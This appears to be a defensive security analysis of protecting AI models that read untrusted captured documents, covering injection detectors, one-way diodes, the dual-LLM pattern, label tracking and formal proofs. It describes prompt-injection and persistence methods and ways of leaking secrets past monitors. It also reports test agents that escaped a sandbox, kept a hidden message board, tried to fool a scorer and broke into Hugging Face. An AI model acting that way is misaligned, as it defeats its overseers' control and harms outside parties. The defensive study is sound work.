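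Even the best models fail when enough people attack them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model fell to at least one (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

A small failure rate also adds up. GPT-6 Sol's score leaves a failure rate of 2.87 per cent. If each injected document independently had that chance of success, an enemy who planted 24 would have an even chance that at least one worked. With 100, the chance would be about 95 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will probably resist the next. But planting documents takes little effort, and David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the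 remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### What false alarms cost at volume

Suppose 10,000 documents arrive in a day and 10 of them contain an injection. The share of alarms that are real depends on the proportion of documents with an injection (*p*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*).

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.822 (Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo) and *f* = 0.01, 7.6 per cent of alarms are real. In 10,000 inputs, the detector raises about 108 alarms, of which 8 are real attacks. Shire and Kim (2026) report a similar figure in *PIDS-Bench*. When one input in 1,000 is an attack, 7 per cent of the alarms from the best detector they trained are correct.

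The false alarms stay the same if the detection rate falls:

| Detection rate | Injections caught | Injections missed | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82.2% (Horizon-Labs, AgentDojo) | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 37.7% (Horizon-Labs, BIPIA) | 4 | 6 | 26 |
| 9.7% (Llama 3.1 8B, camouflaged), assuming 1% false alarms | 1 | 9 | 103 |

If the false-alarm rate really is 1 per cent, a person can review the alarms in about three and a half hours at two minutes per document. Reviewing every document would take 333 hours, so checking only the alarms saves a great deal of time.

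Long documents can make injection detectors less reliable. Many detectors read only 512 tokens at a time, and the 100 kB report is about 25,000 tokens, or 49 segments. A detector that reads only the first segment misses the annex. If it checks all 49 and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a clean report has a 39 per cent chance of triggering at least one. A day's intake of such reports would then produce about 3,900 false alarms and 130 hours of review. To bring the rate back to 1 per cent per report, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one in 5,000 segments, and a threshold that strict will miss more injections.

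Military text may also be unusually likely to trigger false alarms. The best of Shire and Kim's detectors wrongly flagged 31 per cent of harmless public prompts on security-related topics. A simpler detector, whose workings they could inspect, treated words including "directives", "concealed" and "hidden" as evidence of an attack. A genuine enemy directive about concealed fuel stores could contain all three. Shire and Kim retrained the best detector on 419 harmless examples. False alarms on similar, specially written text fell from 48 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31 per cent.

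Discarding flagged documents avoids having to review them but loses their contents. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, an agent behind a detector called PromptGuard finished only 16.19 per cent of its real tasks, because the detector threw out the data the agent needed. An enemy could add an obvious injection to genuine papers so that the agency's filter discards them. Flagged documents should therefore go to quarantine, where a person can still read them.

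### The case for a detector anyway

A detector takes little compute to run and needs no change to the reading model. It catches careless attackers and copied attacks, and it forces skilled enemies to work harder to disguise theirs. An alarm can also be useful intelligence, since a buried instruction to a language model suggests that someone planted the document. If the annex triggers an alarm, the analysts have good reason to distrust the fuel table too, although no detector could have shown that the table was false.

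The best place for the detector is on the high side, after verification. There it checks the same text that the reading model will receive, and nobody who controls the low-side machines can see its verdicts or alter the text afterwards. Plain text may also reduce false alarms. When Liu stripped the markup from harmless software documentation, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 24.6 to 5.6 per cent.

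A document that passes the filters should keep its low-integrity label, because passing doesn't change who wrote it. Under the low-water mark policy, the model that reads the captured report should have no more access to the drone than the enemy officer who planted the report. David C endorses a similar policy.

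## What a one-way inlet does to a hijacked model

If the captured report gets past the detector and the model reading it obeys the paragraph in the annex, the enemy has a model working for them inside a classified network. But the link that brought the report in carries nothing back, and we assume the enclave has no timing leaks or stray management links.

### Which stages of an attack need a way out

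Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide attacks on language-model applications into seven stages, though attackers can skip or combine them. Behind an importing diode, the stages fare as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Needs a way out? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The model reads the injected text | No |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak persuades the model to do something it would normally refuse | No |
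| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and other agents within reach | No |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | No |
| Command and control | The attacker updates the instructions and steers the model remotely | Yes |
| Lateral movement | The instructions spread to other models, users or documents | Not within the enclave |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, corrupts an answer or misuses a tool | Only for theft |

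Stolen data is among the outcomes in 20 of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues list, so a diode would keep attackers from getting the data in more than half of them. But most of the targets were internet-connected office assistants, browsers and coding tools, where theft is the obvious goal. An army that plants a false logistics report is trying to achieve something other than data theft.

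Remote control appears in only two of the 36. It requires that the instructions persist and that the application fetch new ones from the internet. In a 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, an instruction saved in its memory told it to keep checking GitHub, a public code-hosting site, for new commands. A model behind a diode can't request pages from such a site.

The enemy can still send commands in, because the ingest path keeps delivering documents. If the annex causes the model to save an instruction to obey any later report that mentions a certain bridge, the enemy can issue new orders by planting another report that mentions the bridge, though they won't receive a reply.

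The remaining stages can run entirely inside the enclave. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that made email assistants copy its text into outgoing messages, which then infected other assistants. A worm could spread the same way through a shared document store if the reading model copies the annex into its summary and another model reads the summary.

The enemy may not even need a jailbreak to corrupt the reading model's answer, because naming a fuel depot is the model's ordinary work and the enemy only has to make it name the wrong one.

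### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a service on OpenAI's network that downloaded software packages from the internet and supplied them to the sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in this service to make it send requests on their behalf.

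Once online, they found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the package service as a message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that may have been impossible.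 Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198.

These agents broke the rules to get a good score, not because planted text had hijacked them. The motive makes little difference for containment, since a hijacked model with the same tools could try the same routes. The reading model would start from a much weaker position because it has no tools.

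### Would a diode have stopped them?

In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta claims that a design based on diodes would have blocked the attack "at every stage". Dutta is a marketing manager at OPSWAT, which sells diodes. Dutta proposes sealing the test environment and filling an internal package registry through a one-way link. Agents could install approved packages from the registry, but neither they nor the registry could reach the internet.

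Dutta is right about the most serious part. With a one-way mirror, the agents couldn't have sent Hugging Face any packets, even with full control of the registry. The protection would also have worked even if nobody noticed the attack, which matters because OpenAI missed several warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the agents' activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

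The mirror would have had to be the only connection. Some of OpenAI's research workloads could also browse through a web cache, and in May agents used the cache to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI now warns of indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

But "at every stage" goes too far. The agents left their messages inside the package service, where a one-way link to the outside has no effect. METR notes that the service didn't separate its users, and that agents could post with only the permissions needed to install packages. The agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems from 13 to 19 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Dutta's timeline ends on 28 July, about four weeks before the full reports came out, and includes neither the message board nor the attack on the cluster. Preventing either would have taken controls inside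 the environment, such as a separate read-only registry for each agent.

A mirror would also have ruled out tasks that involved browsing the live web. OpenAI allowed package and web access because some tasks needed it. With a mirror, agents could have installed only packages that somebody had already copied in, and a person would have had to request, check and transfer any others. Packages are also programs, so an ingest path can't make them safe by converting them to plain text.

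Missing material can provoke the behaviour the mirror is meant to contain. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that linked to files it couldn't open, and responded by trying to break through the package service. Documents in an enclave will often refer to things the enclave doesn't hold, so its models need an acceptable way to report that they can't finish a task.

OpenAI has since adopted something close to a mirror. High-risk workloads have no direct or indirect internet access, but a cached service is available to the workflows that need it. This limit still depends on the software and settings of the gateways and firewalls that enforce it, but OpenAI can allow live fetching for other research case by case.

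### A contractor's agent on the Pentagon's unclassified network

The contractor's agent that reportedly sent passwords and a network map out of NIPRNet had a much easier route. It needed the internet to do its work, according to TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*. IBTimes UK adds that the contractor's credentials reportedly gave the agent administrative access, and that it could deploy software and create cloud servers. NIST, the US standards agency, had flagged a flaw in the website that received the data. The flaw could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case, or that the agent reached a classified network.

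Accenture, the contractor's employer, bases its denial on an independent investigation and says it met its legal and contractual obligations. It hasn't named the investigators or said whether it denies that the agent was connected and sent data. The Pentagon declined to comment.

A diode would have stopped the reported leak, but it would also have stopped the agent from working. A coding agent that uses a model hosted by its developer has to send prompts to the developer's servers, so doing the same work behind a diode requires a model inside the enclave.

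A one-way inlet allows no outbound destinations. A less strict alternative is to let an agent contact only approved ones. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network should enforce such limits, because a manipulated agent can't reliably block its own leaks. The paper acknowledges that this alone would not stop an agent from telling an approved recipient too much. Approved lists also go out of date. In an attack on Salesforce's agents that Brodt and colleagues describe, researchers showed that an attacker could pay $5 for an expired domain that was still on the approved list.

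### What blindness costs the attacker

An attacker who can see replies can improve an attack one step at a time. Suppose the attack has three steps, each of which works 10 per cent of the time. With feedback, the attacker can repeat each step until it works, which takes 30 attempts on average. An attacker who can't see replies and puts all three steps into one document succeeds once in 1,000 documents on average, and doesn't find out which document worked.

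Blind attackers can compensate by sending more documents. If each succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

At a 1 per cent success rate, 300 tries succeed at least once with 95 per cent probability. Lower rates require more documents:

| Success rate per document | Documents for an even chance | Documents for a 95% chance |
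|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Three hundred documents would fit easily on one abandoned laptop, but adding documents helps much less when the attempts aren't independent. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a trick works on this model at all and that, if it does, it succeeds in one document out of 30. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but if all 300 documents use that trick, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 30 per cent. The enemy would do better to use many different tricks.

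Sending so many injections also makes the campaign easier to notice. A detector with an independent 1 per cent chance of catching each injection has a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the 300. Someone would still have to tell that alarm apart from the day's false ones.

An enemy can rehearse an attack without using the live system. The War Department has named its AI suppliers, so the enemy can practice on commercial versions of their models or download an open-weight one. Brodt and colleagues cite a 2023 technique that worked on several models, and they note that many attackers already plan every step in advance for a chosen application. An attacker who doesn't know the application can use the injected text to instruct the model to work out what it can reach and choose the next step itself. Rehearsal can't reproduce the analysts' exact question or the agency's filter settings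 and instructions to the model.

The enemy may also get some feedback from the battlefield. If a drone flies over the northern depot the day after soldiers find the laptop, the report may have worked. This feedback is slow and ambiguous, since the drone could have gone there for another reason. But an enemy who plants several versions could use it to choose among them.

### Persistence and how to clear it

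An attacker who can't see the results can make up for much of that disadvantage if the effects of each successful step last. The attacker can then send 29 documents for each of the three steps in turn, 87 in all. Each batch has a 95 per cent chance of working, so the whole attack succeeds about 87 per cent of the time. If the model forgets everything between documents, all three steps have to work within one document, and the chance that at least one of 87 documents succeeds is only 8 per cent.

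Brodt and colleagues distinguish between instructions in a stored document, which reach the model only when a search retrieves the document, and instructions that the application saves in long-term memory and loads into every session. Memory is more reliable for the attacker because nobody has to ask a question that matches the planted document.

The simplest remedy is to reset the model for each document. Software starts the reading model from a clean copy, gives it one document and the standing question, saves the answer, and erases the conversation, notes, temporary files and caches. Nothing the annex does to the model can then affect how it reads the next document.

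The erasure has to cover every place the model can write to, including places not usually thought of as storage. OpenAI's staff wiped the message board when they rebuilt the package service in early July, but by 8 July agents had made a new one by putting messages in directory names. The research model behind some of these agents had trained while the original board existed, so the habit may have been in its weights, and erasing files would not remove it from there. An agency should therefore be wary of training a reading model on its own sessions.

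Restarting the model from a fresh state doesn't remove the captured report from the document store. If a search returns the report next month, the model may follow the annex's instructions again in a new session. The agency therefore needs to record everything derived from each document, so that once analysts identify the report as a plant, it can withdraw the report and its summaries together.

Clearing the model's memory after each document also prevents useful comparisons. The model can't detect, for example, that two reports give different figures for the same depot. If its answers consist of fixed fields such as place, date and tonnage, a conventional program can compare them, but broader analysis needs some kind of memory.

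Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, propose a memory that labels each item by its source. It trusts only what the user typed or has confirmed, and treats everything from files, websites and tools as untrusted. Retrieval then works as follows:

1. A quarantined reader without tools searches the untrusted memory.
2. The main agent receives an opaque handle, a reference that it can pass on without seeing the contents.
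3. Before the contents can reach the agent or a sensitive tool, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.
4. A person or a separate model accepts or refuses it.

The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, untrusted memory can reach a sensitive tool only through such a confirmation, and they checked the core of the proof by computer. They also tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants a dormant instruction through one tool call and activates it in a later session. No attacks succeeded in these tests, either when the model verified values itself or when small verifier models did so at the gate.

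A trusted value in PerMIT has an approved origin but may still be false. If an analyst confirms the enemy's false coordinates for the northern depot, those coordinates become trusted. The approval applies to that exact value and tool, with no limit on time or purpose, so approving the coordinates for one flight also approves them for later flights. For military use, approvals should expire.

Separating sources limits how far a hijack can spread. One copy of the model could read captured papers while another reads friendly patrol reports, each with its own store and memory. An instruction in the captured papers could not then change how the other copy reads a patrol report. The copies also shouldn't read each other's notes, because OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. Separation is less useful if the enemy can plant material in both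 sources.

### What the enclave gives up

The reading model can't search the internet for an unfamiliar place name in the captured report, as a human analyst would, because a query is an outgoing message and a hijacked model could put a password in it. Even a query from a model that hasn't been hijacked would reveal what the analysts were interested in. Staff on the low side can attach maps and related articles before sending a document across, but they have to guess what the model will need.

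Live retrieval is impossible for the same reason, so the model has to work from copies. If these arrive nightly, the latest copy may be almost a day old, which matters much more for the location of a convoy than for a map of depots.

Updates become slower too, though the link causes little of the delay. A 1-terabyte set of model files takes about two and a quarter hours to cross a 1-gigabit link, or four and a half if the sender transmits everything twice. Checking and approving the files takes longer, and the surrounding software may need changes. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* identifies rewiring everything built around a model as the hardest part of replacing it. The Pentagon faced this obstacle even though it used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. An enclave may therefore keep an older model that is easier to hijack, which gives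 the enemy more time to practice attacks on it.

The model's developer also can't monitor an enclave whose logs never leave. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, with staff on call around the clock for the most severe alerts. It says the new system would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An agency that wants similar protection has to run its own monitoring on the high side, with cleared staff who understand how models fail and have the authority to stop them. The enemy's text in the logs could also hijack a monitor that is itself a language model, so such a monitor needs the same restrictions as the reading model.

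## Getting answers out: the path from the reading model to the acting agent

Blocking all output from the reading model's enclave would prevent a hijacked model from doing harm, but it would also make a healthy one useless. The agency brought the captured report in to find out where the enemy stores fuel, so the answer has to reach a person or program that can act on it. Designers therefore have to decide what may leave the enclave and in what form.

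### Four layouts

The cheapest layout keeps the reading model and the acting agent in one domain behind a single importing diode. The two exchange text over an ordinary network, and only software settings keep the reading model away from the drone tasking system. A stray password or a badly configured shared service could open a path, as the package service did for OpenAI's test agents.

A stronger layout gives the reading model its own enclave and uses a second diode to carry its answers to the acting agent. The reading model has no other route to the tasking system, and a verifier on the link can limit what crosses to a short form. The acting agent can't send questions back, so someone must set them in advance.

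A two-way link removes that restriction. The acting agent could ask when the fuel deliveries took place, or which page the figures come from, and would often make a better decision. But each question also reveals what the agent is considering to a hijacked model, which gets another chance to steer the agent when it answers. The enemy outside can't see this exchange, but the paragraph in the annex could include an instruction for the model to adapt its answers to the questions.

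Answers can also go only to a screen, where a person reads them and decides what to do. The acting agent receives nothing from the reading model.

| Layout | Can anything leave for the adversary? | Can a hijacked reading model use tools? | Can the text shape what the acting agent does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain behind a single diode | Not over the diode, but the agent's visible actions can carry data | Yes, if the software separation fails | Yes, through any text the agent reads |
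| Own enclave, one-way link to the agent | As above | Only by exploiting software at the far end of the link | Yes, within the permitted form |
| Own enclave, two-way link to the agent | As above | As above, with more software exposed and replies to learn from | Yes, over repeated exchanges |
| Screen only | Only if a person repeats the answer or acts on it | No | Only through a person |

Separating the machines helps a great deal with tool use and much less with influence, because the agency wants the report to influence something.

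A hijacked reading model could leak secrets through the drone's visible movements. Suppose the model holds a secret 20-bit number. It could name the grid square with that number, and an enemy who tracked the drone could work out part of the secret from its destination. Flights are few and tracking is imprecise, so this is a poor way to steal documents. If software resets the model after every report, the model also holds little worth stealing.

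The NCSC discourages the two-way arrangement in a closely related setting: factories, power stations and other industrial sites. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the NCSC (2026) published in January with agencies from six other countries, calls it an anti-pattern to install a diode in each direction and have software on the trusted side process untrusted content and manage the exchange. Andrew Ginter, who writes for the diode vendor Waterfall Security, points out that command-and-control loops work this way (Ginter, in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*).

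A second diode is not enough by itself. The NCSC doesn't count the arrangement as cross-domain if the diode delivers untrusted content to software that is supposed to make the content safe. The NCSC expects hardware to check the content's structure first, which is hard for a PDF but easy for a form with three fields.

### The dual-model pattern

Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023 as a software design for assistants that read email and web pages. Besides the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, and the privileged model, which holds the tools, it has a controller, which is an ordinary program that passes things between them. Suppose an analyst wants a summary of the captured report sent to her commander:

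1. The privileged model asks the controller for a summary of the report.
2. The controller gives the report to the quarantined model and stores the answer under a name, such as SUMMARY-1.
3. The privileged model sees only the name. It tells the controller to send SUMMARY-1 to the commander.
4. The controller replaces the name with the text as it sends the message.

The privileged model never reads text that the enemy could have influenced, so it can't follow instructions planted in the annex. This works well for moving text around but is awkward when the next step depends on the text's content. The privileged model can't decide whether a depot is worth a flight, for example, if it can't see the reading model's answer.

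CaMeL, designed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, handles such cases by having the privileged model write a program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe it as the dual-LLM pattern combined with code generation and tracking of where data came from. For the captured report, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the analyst's request. It writes a short program that opens the report, asks the quarantined model where the fuel is, and files a flight request for that place.
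2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program.
3. The quarantined model returns a location. The interpreter attaches a label to it recording that it came from the captured report.
4. Anything the program computes from the location, such as a route, inherits the label.
5. Before the flight request goes out, a policy checks the labels on its contents. It might refuse a location that comes only from an enemy document, or hold it for approval.

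The annex can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before any model read the report. The annex can still change the location. The label marks the location as suspect for the policy, but can't show whether the location is wrong.

Most parts of this design have a counterpart in hardware:

| Software part | Hardware counterpart |
|---|---|
| Quarantined model | Reading model in its own enclave, with no tools |
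| Privileged model | Acting agent in a separate domain |
| Controller that passes answers | Second one-way link and its proxies |
| Fixed format for answers | Verifier on a programmable chip |
| Label recording an answer's source | The physical port on which the answer arrives |
| Policy check before a tool call | Guard in front of the drone tasking system |
| Interpreter that runs the program | None |

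The port is an unusually reliable indicator of where data came from. If only the reading enclave connects to it, everything that arrives there comes from that enclave, regardless of what any model outputs. But once the acting agent copies an answer into its own files, the port can't show where the copy came from, and the agency depends on software to track its origin. The interpreter is also software, so a flaw in it could undo the separation between the plan and the data.

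### Where the labels fail

Keeping track is harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues found a flaw in CaMeL involving steps that a program skips. In their example, a policy forbids an agent to reveal anything about a customer's bank balance by email. A program with two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, can get around it:

1. Set *tmp* and *rich* to true. Neither has a secret label.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, set *tmp* to false.
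3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send an email.

When the balance is high, step 2 makes *tmp* false and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips the change in step 3, so *rich* stays true and the email goes out. *rich* also stays public, because CaMeL labels only the variables that a program actually changes. When the balance is low, step 3 makes *rich* false and no email goes out. The recipient can therefore tell which side of the threshold the balance is on, even though no label showed a problem. CaMeL also labels values as trusted or untrusted, so the same flaw should let an attacker's answer decide a value that the policy then treats as trusted.

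Retries can also leak secrets. When a program fails, CaMeL has the privileged model try again in a loop that runs outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, in which case the outcome reveals one bit. An attacker who can repeat the loop can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages between attempts to reduce this risk, but without a formal guarantee.

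Garby and colleagues avoid the problem in their own agent, RANDORI, by having the planning model write, test and fix its code in an artificial world where all the data is safe. The code runs on real data only after that, without further retries. An acting agent could test its flight planning on invented forms in the same way.

### What the proofs establish

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) contains proofs about designs of this kind, written so that the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL can check every step. The proofs are about 31,600 lines long and cover 25 small example agents.

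Each proof compares two agents that follow the same plan under the same monitor, a program that allows or refuses tool calls. One contains a model that may obey injected text, and the other, the reference agent, contains a model that never does. The vulnerable agent counts as secure if an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart only when they could also do so with the reference agent. This definition permits disclosures that are part of the agent's job. If an assistant is supposed to send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that extracts the calendar doesn't violate the definition, because the attacker could have obtained it by requesting a meeting.

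The plain dual-LLM pattern fails this test. In Dongol's example, the plan is to read a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, have the quarantined model draft a reply using both, and send the reply. An injection in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which then goes to the attacker. The split prevents the injection from adding a tool call, but not from changing the contents of a call already in the plan.

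Labels can prevent the leak in that example. The draft depends on the private notes, so it carries a private label and the monitor blocks it. This keeps the agent secure however the quarantined model behaves, but it also blocks a legitimate reply. If the attacker can see blocked messages, for example in an error log, the secret still leaks.

Labels also fail if they track data but not which branch of the program runs. In Dongol's example, the program sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so the monitor lets them through, and the attacker learns one fact about the notes. Similarly, a drone's flight order may contain nothing secret, but the enemy can see whether the drone took off. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to label such decisions too, which Dongol leaves for future work.

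Another result covers an agent that reads untrusted text itself, as it might if it shared a domain with the reading model. The agent is secure against leaks if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call and never gives those tools back. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the model's obedience to injections follows a schedule fixed in advance. If the monitor withdraws the tools one step later, an injected call can leak whatever is already in memory. An agent that runs continuously can regain its tools only in a fresh session, with no untrusted text left in the model's context.

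This has the same drawback as the low-water mark policy: an agent that has read the enemy's text can no longer task the drone. Dongol notes that the security test doesn't detect this loss of function, because the reference agent loses the same tools, and that a monitor which refuses everything passes trivially.

Physical separation makes some of the proofs' assumptions easier to check. One is that a model can reach tools only through the monitor. To confirm this in a single domain, an engineer has to examine every service and permission. A separate enclave with one outgoing fibre leaves much less to examine.

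But the proofs cover only leaks. Dongol explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act wrongly without revealing anything, such as the false fuel report. An agent could pass all of these tests and still fly to an empty depot whenever an enemy plants a false report.

### How much a fixed form can carry

Since separation can't stop bad values, the remaining option is to restrict which values can cross. Suppose the reading model must answer with a form that has three fields:

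- **Category:** one of eight, such as fuel, ammunition or vehicles.
- **Confidence:** low, medium or high.
- **Location:** one of a million grid squares, each 100 metres across, in an area 100 km by 100 km.

The capacity of the form is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to fill it in:

log₂(8 × 3 × 1,000,000) = 3 + 1.6 + 19.9 ≈ 24.5 bits

The form can carry 24.5 bits, while a page of 2,500 characters, chosen from the 95 that the ingest verifier allows, can carry about 16,400 bits, or 670 times as much. The form's 24.5 bits can hold about five letters, too few for a sentence that could hijack the acting agent. The agent also has no reason to read a grid number as an instruction. A form like this is therefore very good at stopping the annex from being passed on.

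The verifier must check the fields strictly. The NCSC wants verifiers to pass only data that matches a known good structure with expected values, and to decode any nested content before checking it. If a designer adds an optional "remarks" field of 200 characters, the form gains over 1,300 bits and can again carry a sentence.

The location accounts for 19.9 of the 24.5 bits, though, or 81 per cent. An adversary who controls the reading model can therefore pass little information through the form but can still send the drone wherever they choose.

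The designer could replace the million squares with a list of 50 known depots, which would reduce the location to 5.6 bits and the whole form to 10.2. The drone could then no longer go to an arbitrary hillside where air defences are waiting, but it could still go to the northern depot, which is on the list.

### Why bits do not measure harm

Suppose the form is reduced to one yes-or-no question about whether there is fuel at the northern depot, so it can carry only one bit. If the acting agent launches a drone whenever the answer is yes, the enemy can carry out its plan by controlling that bit.

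Capacity counts the answers an adversary can choose from, but the harm depends on the worst of them. If *V* is the set of permitted answers and *L(v)* is the loss when the agent acts on answer *v*, then:

capacity = log₂ |V|

worst loss = the largest L(v) for any v in V

Removing answers lowers the capacity every time, but lowers the worst loss only if the most damaging answers are among those removed. The two can even move in opposite directions:

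| Output | Capacity | What happens next | What a hijacked model can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: fuel at the northern depot? | 1 bit | A yes launches a drone | A wasted flight at a time the enemy can predict |
| One of 50 depots | 5.6 bits | A drone visits the depot | The same, at a depot of the enemy's choice |
| Any of a million squares | 19.9 bits | Software files the square for later comparison | A false entry in a database |

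The model can also do harm by failing to answer. If it returns nothing, or a form that fails verification, no drone flies, which the enemy may prefer when the report is genuine. The acting agent should therefore treat a missing answer as a fault for someone to investigate, rather than a sign there was nothing to find.

Changing what the agent does with an answer is often more effective than shortening the answer. The agency could keep the same number of bits in the form but, before launching a drone, require a second source that didn't come from the same laptop. It could also keep the form as it is and send a drone only if another one is watching the valley that the enemy wants unobserved.

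A cap on flights limits the total loss, but the adversary may use up the allowance. In one of Dongol's examples, a monitor lets an agent send only one message. The injected call runs first and sends the attacker a private code, so the agent can't send its real reply. Likewise, if only one drone flight is available a day, the false report could use up the flight needed to check a genuine one.

### Endorsing a small set of values

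To act on the form, the agent has to treat an untrusted answer as trustworthy enough to use. Programming-language researchers call this endorsement.

Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit instruction in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label showing whether it is untrusted, secret, both or neither. The language prevents the skipped-step leak described above by halting a program that is about to change less secret data because of a secret. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that untrusted inputs can affect trusted results only by changing whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program that doesn't use endorsement, including agents that write and run their own code.

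Applied to the captured report, this would prevent the drone from ever flying on its contents, so the programmer needs a way to make an exception. In the researchers' example, an agent replies to incoming emails and uses a category as the subject line:

1. A model reads the email in a separate conversation that nothing else shares.
2. It picks a category. The answer has an untrusted label, so the email tool would refuse it.
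3. The program maps the answer onto a short list of allowed categories.
4. It then endorses the result, which removes the untrusted label, and the email tool accepts it.

With *n* categories, the attacker can influence the subject line by at most log₂ *n* bits. Microsoft's related system, FIDES, can also let values from small sets past its checks because they carry so few bits, though its developers left this option off in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that with an implicit exception, nobody can tell from a given run whether a value was meant to get through or leaked. Explicit endorsements appear in the code, where a reviewer can find and question each one.

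The researchers also proved that secrets still can't reach public outputs, whatever untrusted text an attacker chooses and however the program endorses it. By design, endorsement does remove the guarantee that the attacker can't influence trusted results. A programmer can't use the theorems to judge whether a particular exception is wise.

For the captured report, the agency could endorse the fields separately. The category and confidence fields together carry 4.6 bits and might only affect which analyst sees the form first, so it is reasonable to endorse them automatically. The location determines where the drone goes, so it should keep its untrusted label until something other than the report supports it.

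### Abstract instructions in industrial control

Industrial engineers face a similar problem when an outside system, perhaps an AI model in the cloud, directs how a plant runs. The NCSC recommends using simple data formats and checking the data against a schema that precisely defines the permitted structure and values. Ginter reads this as advice to send abstract instructions instead of raw values, although he acknowledges that the guidance doesn't use the word "abstraction".

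In Ginter's example, a cloud model could tell a controller to tilt a drum by 23.2 degrees and heat it to 352 °C. A firewall is very unlikely to be able to determine whether those settings are safe. The model could instead request the drum's "low" or "high" position and 73 per cent of the permitted temperature range, which software inside the plant would convert into real settings. Every percentage from 0 to 100 corresponds to a safe temperature, so the schema check also confirms that the setting is within safe limits. Ginter concedes that most plants have to use whatever protocol their vendors provide.

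The acting agent could use the same idea. The reading model would fill in a form with "depot 14, standard reconnaissance", and trusted software would look up the coordinates and plan a route that avoids known air defences. A hijacked model couldn't then specify a low pass over a particular hill, because the form has no field for it.

The comparison fails because an agency can't list safe depots in advance. Engineers know a drum's safe temperature range before any instruction arrives, but a flight to the northern depot is right only if the fuel is there. Abstraction can rule out flights that are always a mistake, but not one that is a mistake only because the report is false.

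The NCSC also recommends that monitoring and analytics systems in a plant be able to observe the equipment but not control it. Similarly, the reading model should describe what the report contains and leave the choice of action to the agent. "The report puts 400 tonnes at depot 14" is a better output than "fly to depot 14" because the agent can check the first against satellite images. This benefit is lost if the agent responds to every such statement by launching a flight.

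### When human approval is a real check

A person can look for outside evidence that the form lacks. Reviewing results also takes far less time than reviewing every incoming document. If a day's 10,000 documents lead to 40 proposed flights, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flight finishes in under seven hours, whereas reading every document for two minutes would take 333 hours.

An injection can exploit a user's approval if the approval isn't tied to a specific message. Dongol compares two versions of an assistant that needs its user's permission to send a message. In one, permission covers the next message, whatever it contains. After the user approves a harmless reply, an injection sends her private data first. This uses up the permission, so her reply never goes out. In the other version, permission covers only the exact message she saw. An injected call succeeds only if it sends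 that same message, so every approved reply goes out and no other message does.

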